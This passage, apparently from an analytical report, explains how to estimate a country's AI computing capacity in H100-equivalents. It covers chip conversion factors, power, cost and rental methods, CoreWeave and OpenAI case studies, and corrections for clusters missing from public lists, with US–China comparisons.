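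The newest chips add a third precision, 4-bit. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 TFLOP/s for dense 4-bit operations. Dividing that by 1,979, the H100's 8-bit rating, gives a conversion factor of 4.5, nearly double the correct one. Because the H100 has no 4-bit mode, the analyst has to find the B200's 8-bit rating and use that instead.

Comparing chips at the same precision can still overstate an older chip's performance. The 910C's factor of 0.77 compares it with the H100 at 16 bits. For a training run in 8-bit floating point, the H100 doubles its speed and the 910C does not, so the 910C is worth only about 0.38 of an H100. The A100 can do 8-bit arithmetic only with whole numbers, which are of little use for training, so its factor for the same run is 0.16.

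### One name, several speeds

A chip's name doesn't always determine its rating. The plug-in H100 has a factor of 0.76, although most large clusters use the faster version. The problem is worse for the Ascend 910B, which Huawei sells in several variants. *NeutronSparse* gives 280 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, *AscendFHE* gives 295 for the 910B3, and *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives 376 for a version with 24 working cores. The factor therefore ranges from 0.28 to 0.38, so the 600,000 910Bs in Zakaria's count are equivalent to between 170,000 and 228,000 H100e. His total of about 202,000 is near the middle of that range, which is reasonable because nobody knows the mix of variants.

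Manufacturing defects partly explain the variants. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the 910B has fewer cores than the original Ascend 910, probably because Huawei's suppliers could not make enough flawless chips. CSET also found that the official peak speed rose by 80 TFLOP/s from the 910 to the 910B, but that 20 TFLOP/s of this increase appears to come from a change in how Huawei calculates the peak. That is about 6% of the 910B's rating, so it matters less than the choice of variant.

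Analysts also have to check what "chip" means in each source. The word can refer to a single piece of silicon, called a die, or to a finished package that holds several. *SMC-AI* (2026) describes an Ascend 910 package with two dies, each with its own 64 GB of memory. An analyst who mistakes a count of these dies for a count of packages will double the total. Nvidia has used both conventions for the same rack. It announced the rack in 2025 as NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it NVL72 in 2026, counting packages.

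### From a chip count

When the number and type of chips are public, the conversion is one multiplication per chip type. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. At 0.656 H100e each, that is about 460,000 H100e. Epoch AI publishes 470,000, presumably because it used an unrounded chip count.

The chip count is usually the weakest part of the conversion. Cloud companies often announce "more than 4,000" or "thousands" of chips, and in such cases Pilz and colleagues chose a plausible number and recorded their reasoning. Some companies do the conversion themselves. Tesla disclosed that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, but not how it had calculated that figure. Epoch AI accepted the figure for its estimates of chip ownership. Doing so is tolerable for a single company, but a national total that includes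 many such figures may mix several definitions of the unit.

### From power capacity

Pilz and colleagues calculate a cluster's peak power demand as follows:

*facility power = rated power per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE*

The 2.03 covers the other computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, network switches and storage. Pilz and colleagues derived it from the specifications of Nvidia's own H100 server. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power and accounts for cooling and electrical losses. They use a PUE of 1.10 for AI data centres in 2025.

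To estimate chips from power, an analyst turns the formula round. An H100 has a rated power of 700 W. If a 100 MW site contains only H100s and the 100 MW is facility power, the number of chips is

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000 \text{ W}}{700 \text{ W} \times 2.03 \times 1.10} \approx 64{,}000$$

If the 100 MW is IT power, no PUE adjustment is needed, and it would support about 70,000 H100s. The difference between IT and facility power is only 10% at an efficient site, but Epoch AI allows for PUE values of up to 1.7, at which 100 MW of facility power would support only about 41,000 H100s.

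The type of chip matters more than the definition of power. Epoch AI's figures for chips and sites give these results for 100 MW of IT power:

| Chips in the site | H100e |
|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C, as at Horinger | 48,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 69,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 75,000 |
| Google TPUs, recent mix | 101,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell generation) | 121,000 |

The Horinger row comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000 H100e on 170 MW. If an analyst assumed Blackwell chips at an unidentified Chinese site that used Ascends, the result would be 2.5 times the true figure. The number of H100e per megawatt also changes as owners buy newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 640 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2024 and 916 a year later.

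The multiplier of 2.03 also needs adjusting for newer chips, which use a larger share of a server's power. Epoch AI puts the IT power of a B200 at 2,080 W and that of a B300 at 2,258 W, or 1.7 and 1.6 times the power of the chip alone. Using 2.03 for them would underestimate the number of chips by 15% to 21%. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a single multiplier is a limitation. They found a correlation of 0.97 between their calculated power figures and the ones owners reported, but the clusters vary so much in size that the correlation would be high even if individual estimates were often wrong by a third.

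An analyst should also check that the power figure is a peak. The Top500 reports average power during its benchmark, and Pilz and colleagues multiply these figures by 1.5 to estimate the peak. Electricity consumption is an even worse basis for estimating peak power, because a data centre's average draw is usually well below its maximum.

### From cost

Cost is the least reliable of the three. The formula that Pilz and colleagues use is

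*hardware cost = price per chip × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85*

The 1.64 covers the rest of the server, and the 1.23 covers the network between servers, which makes up about 19% of the final cost. The 0.85 is a 15% discount for large buyers. Epoch AI uses a price of $28,000 per chip for H100s bought in 2024. Each one therefore adds about $48,000 to the cost of a cluster, and $1 billion buys about 21,000 H100s.

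Pilz and colleagues estimate that the true cost has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about three of their result. The same uncertainty applies when converting cost to chips, so the $1 billion cluster could have anywhere from 7,000 to 62,000 H100s. The range is wide partly because chip makers keep their wholesale prices private and discounts vary. Analysts' figures imply that Microsoft got 33% off, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory seems to have got close to 50%.

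Announced sums often include much more than hardware, such as land, buildings or several years of operation. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for Stargate Abilene. That is $100,000 per chip, but Epoch AI puts the usual price at under $50,000 even with networking. An analyst who knew only the $40 billion total and divided it by the usual price would have estimated at least 800,000 chips, twice the reported number.

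Rental spending needs a different formula because it buys hours, not chips. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year on cloud computing at the end of 2024, and that it paid $1.95 for each hour of one H100e. A year has 8,760 hours, so

$$\frac{\$3.58 \text{ billion}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000, much narrower than the interval for purchase costs. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from converting annual totals into the spending rate on a single day, which is difficult when a company's spending nearly triples in a year.

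### CoreWeave: from 850 MW to 781,000 H100e

Fleets contain several generations of chips, so a single figure for watts per chip isn't enough. Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, shows how to deal with this. CoreWeave had 53,000 chips and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. It added 197,000 chips and 290 MW in 2024, or 1,472 W per chip. Nearly all of the added chips must have been H100s or H200s (the Hopper generation), because these made up 95% of the AI chips Nvidia sold that year.

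As a check, Epoch AI calculated the power from the server's specifications. A Hopper server draws 1,275 W per chip, and adding 14% for the remaining IT equipment brings this to 1,454 W, almost the same as CoreWeave's figure. This also supports Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave reports IT power, since facility power would have come to about 1,600 W per chip.

For 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which rose by 490 MW to 850 MW. Epoch AI estimated the number of new chips by dividing the added power among Hopper, B200 and B300 chips, using each type's watts per chip. It assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that the delay between sale and installation shrank from one quarter at the start of the year to about five weeks at the end. This gave about 247,000 new chips, or between 508,000 and 556,000 H100e. Adding about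 249,000 older chips brought the fleet to about 497,000 chips, or 781,000 H100e.

The 90% interval, 758,000 to 805,000, is too narrow. It allows for errors in Nvidia's sales figures, the delay and the power per chip, but not for the chance that CoreWeave's purchases differed from the market's. If CoreWeave had bought only B200s in 2025, the total would be nearly 840,000.

Epoch AI compared the result with CoreWeave's revenue. It assumed rents of $2 an hour for Hopper chips and $3 for Blackwells, and that customers pay for 80% of the available hours. This gives an estimated revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The match rules out gross errors but not smaller ones, since a rent 20% higher or lower would be just as plausible.

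The other comparison was with Stargate Abilene, which has 510,000 H100e on 590 MW by Epoch AI's figures, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would support 734,000 H100e, only 6% below the estimate, which works out at 919 per megawatt. But Abilene's ratio should be clearly higher than CoreWeave's, because Abilene has Blackwell chips, while about half of CoreWeave's are less efficient Hoppers. At the 2,080 W per Blackwell chip that Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave, Abilene's power would support over 700,000 H100e. Either Abilene has a lot of spare power capacity, or Blackwell chips need more than 2,080 W each in practice.

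Epoch AI also gives a larger total of 852,000 H100e, which includes chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed. The chip counts behind this total are inconsistent. The older chips, the 2025 additions and the 79,000 in storage sum to 575,000, but the published chip count is 520,000. The figure for deployed chips doesn't depend on this step and is better for counting operating compute.

### OpenAI: from 1.9 GW to 1.74 million H100e

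OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity but not its chips. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the capacity added each year to chips using Nvidia's sales mix, as it did for CoreWeave, but weights the mix by power rather than by number of chips. In its example, Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 W each and a million A100s that need 1,000 W each. The H100s account for 60% of the power, so a customer that adds 100 MW gets 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s. This is 40,000 of each chip, which together equal about 53,000 H100e.

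Epoch AI adjusts the 1.9 GW figure before converting it. Rounding could put the figure off by up to 50 MW, and OpenAI's own count might be slightly wrong. Epoch AI also sees a 10% chance that OpenAI was reporting facility power rather than IT power, though that would imply a surprisingly low total of just over a million H100e. The adjusted IT power is 1,950 MW, which converts to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That range, roughly a quarter either way, is more realistic than CoreWeave's.

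OpenAI's spending on cloud computing offers a fairly independent check on the power estimate, because it uses rental prices instead of watts. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, from which Epoch AI calculated 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025. That is within 6% of the power estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

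Capacity and spending figures are less consistent for Anthropic. A leaked OpenAI memo credited it with 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or rented cheaper chips. The memo could also be wrong, since OpenAI was estimating a competitor's capacity. Uncertainty about Anthropic's mix of chips matters little, since raising Trainium2's share of its fleet from 20% to 80% lowers the compute estimate by only 15%.

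### Memory and networking

An H100e figure reflects only arithmetic speed. Memory speed often matters more in inference, because the chip has to read the model's values again and again as it generates text. The ranking of chips changes a great deal when memory bandwidth is the measure:

| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
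| B200 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The last two chips have the same computing silicon and therefore the same factor, but the 950DT can read its memory 2.5 times as fast. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing a user's prompt, which needs more arithmetic, and the 950DT for work that depends more on memory.

The choice of measure greatly affects comparisons between countries. In one scenario, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Nvidia's output would then be nearly 200 times Huawei's in arithmetic speed, but only 71 times in memory bandwidth.

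The unit also doesn't measure networking. Nvidia built the H800 for China as an H100 that exchanges data with other chips more slowly, because American export rules at the time limited that speed. The H800 still counts as a full H100e. Poor networking between servers is easier to fix. Pilz and colleagues estimate that an upgrade costs 10% to 20% as much as the whole cluster, so they kept poorly networked systems in their dataset.

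### Rated and measured speed

It is also unclear whether Chinese chips reach their rated speeds. *Ascend to Science* (2026) tested this with large 16-bit matrix multiplications, the operation that the ratings describe. The 910B reached 259 TFLOP/s, or 69% to 93% of its rating, depending on the variant. The 910C reached 324 TFLOP/s, probably on only one of its two dies. That would be about 83% of the die's rating, which fits the paper's description of its results as high fractions of the peak, whereas 324 TFLOP/s is only 41% of the rating for the whole package. On tasks limited by memory, the 910C was only modestly faster than the 910B.

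So the arithmetic ratings are broadly accurate, and any large shortfall must come from something else, most likely software. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, as a separate codebase with only some of the Nvidia version's features.

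The evidence on inference is more favourable to Huawei. According to XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, DeepSeek reported that the 910C was 60% as fast as an H100, but it has since deleted the reports and the details are unavailable. In its paper on the CloudMatrix 384, Huawei claims that its chips produce more output per rated TFLOP/s than Nvidia's. Huawei had an obvious interest in that result, and one of its scientists said the company published the paper to build confidence in Chinese chips.

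Another drawback of basing the unit on measured performance is that it changes quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked how fast several chips could run a new DeepSeek model. The output of AMD's MI355X rose more than a hundredfold in about a month, purely because of better software. That case is extreme because the model barely worked on the chip at first. But even on Nvidia's B200, where the software worked from the start, output per megawatt rose about 1.7-fold in six weeks. Conversion factors from the first week would therefore have been badly wrong by the sixth.

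Broken chips also reduce real capacity. Zakaria notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. There is no public data on failure rates in China to support a specific discount.

Rated H100e is the better unit for the main total because anyone can recalculate it from a specification sheet and the result stays the same from month to month. However, arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many users a country's chips could serve, so there is a good case for adjusted units when that is the question. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, also takes account of memory and communication between chips. But such an index depends on the models and software its designers choose, and few independent tests of Chinese chips exist. Where inference matters, memory bandwidth can be reported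 in a second column beside rated H100e.

For China, measuring chips by memory bandwidth changes the total more than a discount for weak software would. Counting each 910C as 0.6 of an H100 instead of 0.77, to allow for weak software, would lower Zakaria's count of chips inside the country by about 110,000 H100e, or 6%. The H20s in that count add only 224,000 H100e, but they have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s, which equals the entire count in H100e.

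## Correcting for clusters that are missing from the list

Even a careful search finds only some of a country's clusters. To estimate the total, an analyst divides the sum of the list by its coverage, the share of the true total that the list captures:

$$\text{national total} = \frac{\text{sum of listed clusters}}{\text{coverage}}$$

If the listed clusters add up to 200,000 H100e and coverage is 20%, the total is 1 million. The hard part is estimating coverage, especially when it is low. Lowering the estimate from 80% to 70% raises the total by 14%, but lowering it from 20% to 10% doubles the total.

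### Four ways to measure coverage

Pilz and colleagues arrived at the figure of 10% to 20% for their dataset by measuring coverage in four ways, starting with chip production.

| Chip | Reported production to the end of 2024 | In the dataset | Published coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
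| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |

The published range for the H100 doesn't match the chip counts beside it, which give 18% to 33%. The coverage figure for the chips Nvidia designed for China (the H20, the H800 and the A800, a version of the A100) has a similar problem. Pilz and colleagues put it at about 2%, but 2,000 chips out of at least 1.2 million is less than 0.2%. They may have included 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owns, which would bring coverage to almost 3%, though they left those chips out of the main analysis because they weren't sure all of them were in one place.

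Across all chip types, the dataset has 1.2 million of 9.6 to 13.1 million chips, or 9% to 12.5%. This average counts a slow chip the same as a fast one. Weighting the chips by arithmetic speed raises coverage to roughly 14% to 21%, because the dataset covers H100s relatively well and they are three to four times as fast as A100s and older TPUs. (This calculation treats every TPU as a TPU v4, which is about 0.27 of an H100, and omits the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, since nobody has published a trustworthy count of them.)

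The production figures are rough. The upper figure for the H100 assumes that Nvidia made about a million per quarter in 2024, based on one analyst's estimate of up to 1.5 million in the fourth quarter. The TPU figure assumes that Google made as many in 2024 as it probably did in 2023.

The second measure compares the dataset with the number of Nvidia chips that each company reportedly had at the end of 2024.

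| Company | Reported chips | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 33% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |

Pilz and colleagues put coverage for CoreWeave at 23%, apparently because they divided by its whole fleet of 250,000 chips. Coverage for all eight companies together is 14% to 16%.

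A zero in this table can mean that the researchers knew of clusters but left them out. They identified two Tencent clusters but could not determine the performance or hardware of either. Amazon had announced clusters of 20,000 H100s without saying whether the chips were on one campus, so the researchers excluded them. The table also omits clusters for which the dataset has a computing speed but no chip type. Such clusters are especially common in China, so the table understates coverage of Chinese companies.

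Pilz and colleagues compared the combined 16-bit speed of the Chinese clusters on their list with a national total from the market research firm IDC.

| End of year | Listed (FLOP/s) | IDC total (FLOP/s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05 × 10^19 | 7.50 × 10^19 | 14% |
| 2021 | 1.88 × 10^19 | 1.55 × 10^20 | 12% |
| 2022 | 3.46 × 10^19 | 2.60 × 10^20 | 13% |
| 2023 | 4.18 × 10^19 | 4.17 × 10^20 | 10% |
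| 2024 | 1.46 × 10^20 | 7.25 × 10^20 | 20% |

The calculation for 2024 is

$$\frac{1.46 \times 10^{20}}{7.25 \times 10^{20}} \approx 0.20$$

Coverage doubled in 2024 alone, although the researchers describe it as consistently between 10% and 20%. Listed Chinese compute grew 3.5-fold that year while IDC's total grew 1.7-fold, so about half of the apparent growth came from better coverage.

The fourth measure uses the 25 largest known training runs. For each run, Pilz and colleagues checked whether their dataset contained a cluster that the developer used or could plausibly have used. It did for 12 runs, but three of these matches are clusters that they knew about only from reports of the training run itself. The dataset had matches for 16 of the 25 largest Chinese runs, but six of those are for versions of Alibaba's Qwen model, which Alibaba may have trained on the same few clusters. This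 measure counts models rather than compute, so its result of about half can't be used in the scaling formula. The result suggests that the dataset covers clusters behind well-known models much better than other clusters.

### Matching the coverage figure to the list

A coverage figure is valid only for a list that uses the same unit and definition of what counts. The 20% figure for China is for 16-bit FLOP/s. Dividing the same dataset's H100e total for China, 110,000, by 0.20 gives 550,000, which is less than IDC's total for three months earlier, equivalent to 733,000 H100s at 16 bits.

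The discrepancy comes from mismatched ratings. Pilz and colleagues always divide by the H100's 8-bit rating, which halves the H100e of any system with only a 16-bit rating. Measured at 16 bits, the Chinese clusters had 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025. Dividing that by 20% coverage and by the H100's 16-bit rating gives about 950,000 H100e, over 70% more than the mismatched calculation.

IDC's total also includes installations that are too small for the dataset, so Pilz and colleagues note that their coverage of clusters that meet their definition is probably higher than 20%. If a fifth of China's compute were in small installations, for example, coverage of the larger clusters would be 25%. An estimate of all the country's compute would still divide the dataset's total by 20%, because dividing by 25% would give the total for larger clusters only.

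Including planned systems would inflate the dataset's coverage. They account for another 920,000 H100s, enough to more than double its apparent coverage of that chip.

Estimated coverage also depends on which outside total is used. The journalist Gu reported that IDC, in an estimate published with the server maker Inspur, put China's AI compute in 2024 at 725.3 EFLOPS. In a listing document on HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange, the consultancy Frost & Sullivan put it at 526 EFLOPS. Coverage is 20% with the first total and 28% with the second. The Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) gives a total of 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, which would make coverage 162%, which is impossible.

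The same article gives 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, and CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report from a Chinese government research institute, specifies that this figure is 16-bit. China's compute can't have grown almost ninefold in six months, so the 90 EFLOPS must be based on a different definition. An analyst who compared a smaller list of clusters with the 90 EFLOPS might have calculated coverage of, say, 60% and not noticed anything wrong.

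### Why one multiplier fails

The average coverage in the dataset is about 10% by chip type and 15% by company. Dividing each group's listed chips by these averages gives very poor estimates of the group's total:

| Group | Listed | Coverage applied | Scaled total | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 830,000 | 10% | 8.3 million | 2.5–4.5 million |
| Google TPUs | 95,000 | 10% | 950,000 | over 4 million |
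| Meta's H100s | 149,000 | 15% | 990,000 | 350,000 |
| Google's H100s | 8,000 | 15% | 53,000 | 170,000 |
| ByteDance's Nvidia chips | 8,000 | 15% | 53,000 | 310,000 |

These errors cancel only if the country has the same mix of chips and owners as the sample used to measure average coverage, which is unlikely for any country.

Coverage varies mainly because some organisations have more reason to publish than others. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and benefit from publicity about successful projects. Google has much less reason to announce where it installs TPUs for its own use. A large cloud company may publicise its biggest cluster to impress investors, but it gains nothing by listing the smaller ones. Governments are usually more open than companies, so a list probably overstates the global share of countries where public supercomputers make up much of the compute.

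Chinese owners have more reason than most to keep their clusters secret. Announcements of Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American sanctions, including on the manufacturer Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centres. Companies with smuggled chips have an even stronger motive, and Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 chips in 2024. The number of Chinese systems the researchers added to the dataset fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024. They conclude that secrecy has had little effect on coverage. The comparison with IDC's totals supports that conclusion for China as a whole, but it can't show whether particular kinds of owner are missing.

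The companies that publish the least about their clusters also own the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If their share keeps rising, a list based on public announcements will cover a smaller fraction of total compute, even if the search for clusters is just as thorough.

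It is better to divide the list into groups and correct each one separately:

$$\text{national total} = \frac{L_1}{c_1} + \frac{L_2}{c_2} + \dots + U$$

Each *L* is the listed compute in one group, and each *c* is that group's coverage. *U* is an outside estimate for groups with no listed clusters, such as Apple in this dataset, because multiplying their listed total of zero would still give zero.

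The groups must not overlap, because correcting for missing TPUs and then for missing Google clusters would count many of the same chips twice. Chips in the United States might be divided into Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, each hyperscaler's Nvidia chips, and everyone else's chips. Chips in China might be divided into imported Nvidia chips and domestic chips, with each split between the large internet companies and other owners. If a group's coverage is unknown, an analyst has to guess it from a similar group's coverage, which is usually more accurate than using the overall average.

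Cluster size needs its own correction because large clusters are easier to find. Suppose a list captures 60% of the compute in large clusters and 10% of the compute in small ones, and two countries have these totals (the numbers are invented):

| | Country A (H100e) | Country B (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, large clusters | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Listed, small clusters | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Listed total | 650,000 | 110,000 |
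| Corrected total | 1.5 million | 600,000 |

Country A has 5.9 times as much compute on the list, but only 2.5 times as much after correcting for missing clusters. This may be relevant to China, which has many small, scattered data centres.

Epoch AI has tried to reduce this bias in its newer database of data centres. According to its *Methodology*, the analysts accept smaller sites outside the United States than inside it. They also limit the database, with some exceptions, to sites that began operating in 2024 or later, so a national total based on it needs a separate allowance for older data centres.

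### How firm are the American and Chinese shares?

In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the older dataset and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. These are shares of the list. They are also the countries' shares of the world's compute only if the list covers both countries equally well. The true ratio is

$$\text{US lead} = 5 \times \frac{\text{coverage of China}}{\text{coverage of the US}}$$

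If each country's coverage can be anywhere from 10% to 20%, the American lead can be anywhere from 2.5 to 10 times. The shares in this table assume 15% coverage for the rest of the world.

| Coverage of the US | Coverage of China | US lead | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.5 times | 63% | 25% |
| 15% | 15% | 5 times | 75% | 15% |
| 10% | 20% | 10 times | 84% | 8% |

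The starting ratio also depends on the unit. It is 4.8 in 16-bit FLOP/s but 7.7 in H100e (850,000 against 110,000), because the H100e method halves the figure for systems with only a 16-bit rating, and many of those seem to be Chinese. Pilz and colleagues describe the American total as "almost 9 times" China's, which is higher than either ratio from their own data.

One large cluster can also change the result. xAI's Colossus had about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, slightly more than all the listed Chinese clusters together. If it had been missing from the list, the American total at that precision would have been 3.7 times the Chinese total instead of 4.8 times.

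Pilz and colleagues nevertheless consider the distribution between countries broadly representative, because they could check it against other data and because coverage of China, at 10% to 20%, was similar to their estimate for the United States. However, they had a national total only for China. Their American figure has to come from worldwide chip production and the holdings of a few companies, so the two coverage estimates don't measure the same thing.

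The dataset has 17% to 21% of the reported chips for the six American companies, but only 1.5% for ByteDance and Tencent. This gap is more likely to exist because many Chinese chips are in entries that don't name the chip type than because coverage of all Chinese compute is that low. If it were, the formula would give China more than twice as much compute as the United States, which is implausible.

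The near-absence of TPUs is stronger evidence that the list's distribution is not representative. The list is missing at least 3.9 million TPUs, equivalent to about 1.05 million H100s if they are similar to the TPU v4. That is more than all the American compute on the list, and most of it is probably in the United States, where Google has its largest known sites. On its own, this omission would mean the list understates the American lead.

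But the list also lacks nearly all of the Nvidia chips made for China. Those 1.2 million chips amount to between 210,000 and 350,000 H100e, depending on the mix of H800s and A800s, or two to three times the Chinese total on the list. Adding both groups of missing chips gives the United States about 1.9 million H100e and China 320,000 to 460,000, which reduces the American lead from 7.7 times to between 4 and 6. Adding the H100s missing from the list would widen the lead again, since American companies bought most of them.

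The tenfold lead in the table is hard to reconcile with chip production. It requires the list to cover only 10% of American compute, which would put more than 9 million H100e in the United States. The production figures that Pilz and colleagues collected total only 5 to 7 million for the whole world, though they leave out some custom chips. The shares that Epoch AI derives from customs and production data, 72% and about 10%, don't depend on finding clusters and imply a lead of about seven times. The United States is therefore clearly several times ahead, but the cluster list can't determine whether the lead is fourfold or eightfold.

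Other publications often repeat the shares without mentioning this uncertainty. Epoch AI wrote on its dataset page that the United States "contains about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance" as of May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil. The figure is a share of the total performance of the listed clusters, not of the number of clusters worldwide.

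The older shares are even less certain. China's share of the list rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to a peak of about 40% at the start of 2022, and Pilz and colleagues don't know whether the rise was real. Coverage of China was 12% at the end of 2021, no higher than in the surrounding years. So if the peak is an artefact, the list was probably missing an unusual number of American clusters.

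### When the correction is circular

In the Chinese example, the outside total that determines coverage is also the number that the analyst wants. Coverage is the listed sum divided by IDC's total, so dividing the listed sum by coverage simply returns IDC's total:

$$\frac{1.46 \times 10^{20}}{1.46 \times 10^{20} \,/\, 7.25 \times 10^{20}} = 7.25 \times 10^{20}$$

Calling this a bottom-up estimate of China's compute would be misleading, because the clusters cancel out of the calculation. The result would be the same if the researchers had found half as many, and any error in IDC's figure carries over into the result.

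The correction adds information only if the analyst measures coverage on one set of clusters and applies it to another. This assumes that coverage is the same for both, which is risky. For China, coverage at the end of each year from 2020 to 2023 was between 10% and 14%. An analyst who applied that range to the 2024 list would have estimated a total of 1.0 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 1.4 to 2 times IDC's figure.

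Applying a worldwide coverage figure to one country carries the same risk. Epoch AI measures the coverage of its newer database against its own estimate of chip sales. In November 2025, when the database had 13 large American sites, Epoch AI estimated that they held about 15% of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, coverage had reached 44% across 86 sites by September 2026, and it is now 46%. Dividing the database's world total by 46% only returns the chip-sales estimate. An analyst can get a new estimate by dividing a country's total by 46%, but it will be poor if coverage in that country differs from the worldwide figure.

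Coverage in China almost certainly differs from the 46% average. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a website that maps Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, and attributes this to what researchers can verify from open sources. Dividing the 204,000 H100e at Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab by 46% gives 440,000 for the whole country, far below Zakaria's earlier count of 1.8 million. The two sites are about 11% of that count. Coverage of the United States must therefore be above average. If 90% of the listed compute is American and the United States has 72% of the world's compute, American coverage is about 58%.

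The training-run test partly avoids the circularity because it doesn't need an outside total. If someone compiles a list of large models without looking at the cluster data, the share of models with a matching cluster directly measures how often the search for clusters succeeds. Pilz and colleagues used their list of models to find some of the clusters, so they had to mark those matches separately. Excluding those matches, the dataset has a cluster for 9 of the 25 largest runs worldwide and 12 of the 25 largest Chinese ones. The same test would work with other independent lists, such as electricity permits or construction contracts, and could include smaller clusters that never trained a famous model.

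An analyst who uses an outside total can still use the list to help divide that total among locations and owners, but can't use the total as an independent check on the result. An estimate for China that has been scaled up to match IDC's figure will always agree with it, as will a world estimate scaled up to match chip sales.

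## Checking the total against chip supply

Analysts can also estimate a country's compute by counting the chips that entered the country or that its own companies made. This count doesn't depend on a complete list of clusters. It can miss smuggled chips, because nobody declares them, and chips that the country's companies rent abroad, because those never enter the country.

### From revenue to chip counts

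A handful of companies design nearly all of the world's AI chips, and most of them publish accounts. To count Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI takes the revenue from AI hardware that Nvidia reports each quarter, estimates from company statements which types of chip it was selling, and divides by price:

$$\text{chips of one type} = \frac{\text{revenue from that type}}{\text{average price}}$$

In the simplest example, AMD disclosed that it sold $390 million of its MI308X chips to China in 2025. Epoch AI puts the price at $12,000 per chip, which gives 32,500 chips.

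The chip count depends on the assumed price, so if the real price is 10% higher, the number of chips is 9% lower. Nvidia's count can be checked directly, because the company announced that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwells through October 2025. Counting each Hopper as 1 H100e and each Blackwell as 2.5, these come to 11.5 million H100e, or about 10 million if the Hopper figure includes the slower H20s.

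Adding the chips of Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei brings the world total to about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Google's TPUs account for almost 4 million of these, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The total omits the smaller Chinese chip makers and some custom chips, including the hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips that Meta has installed.

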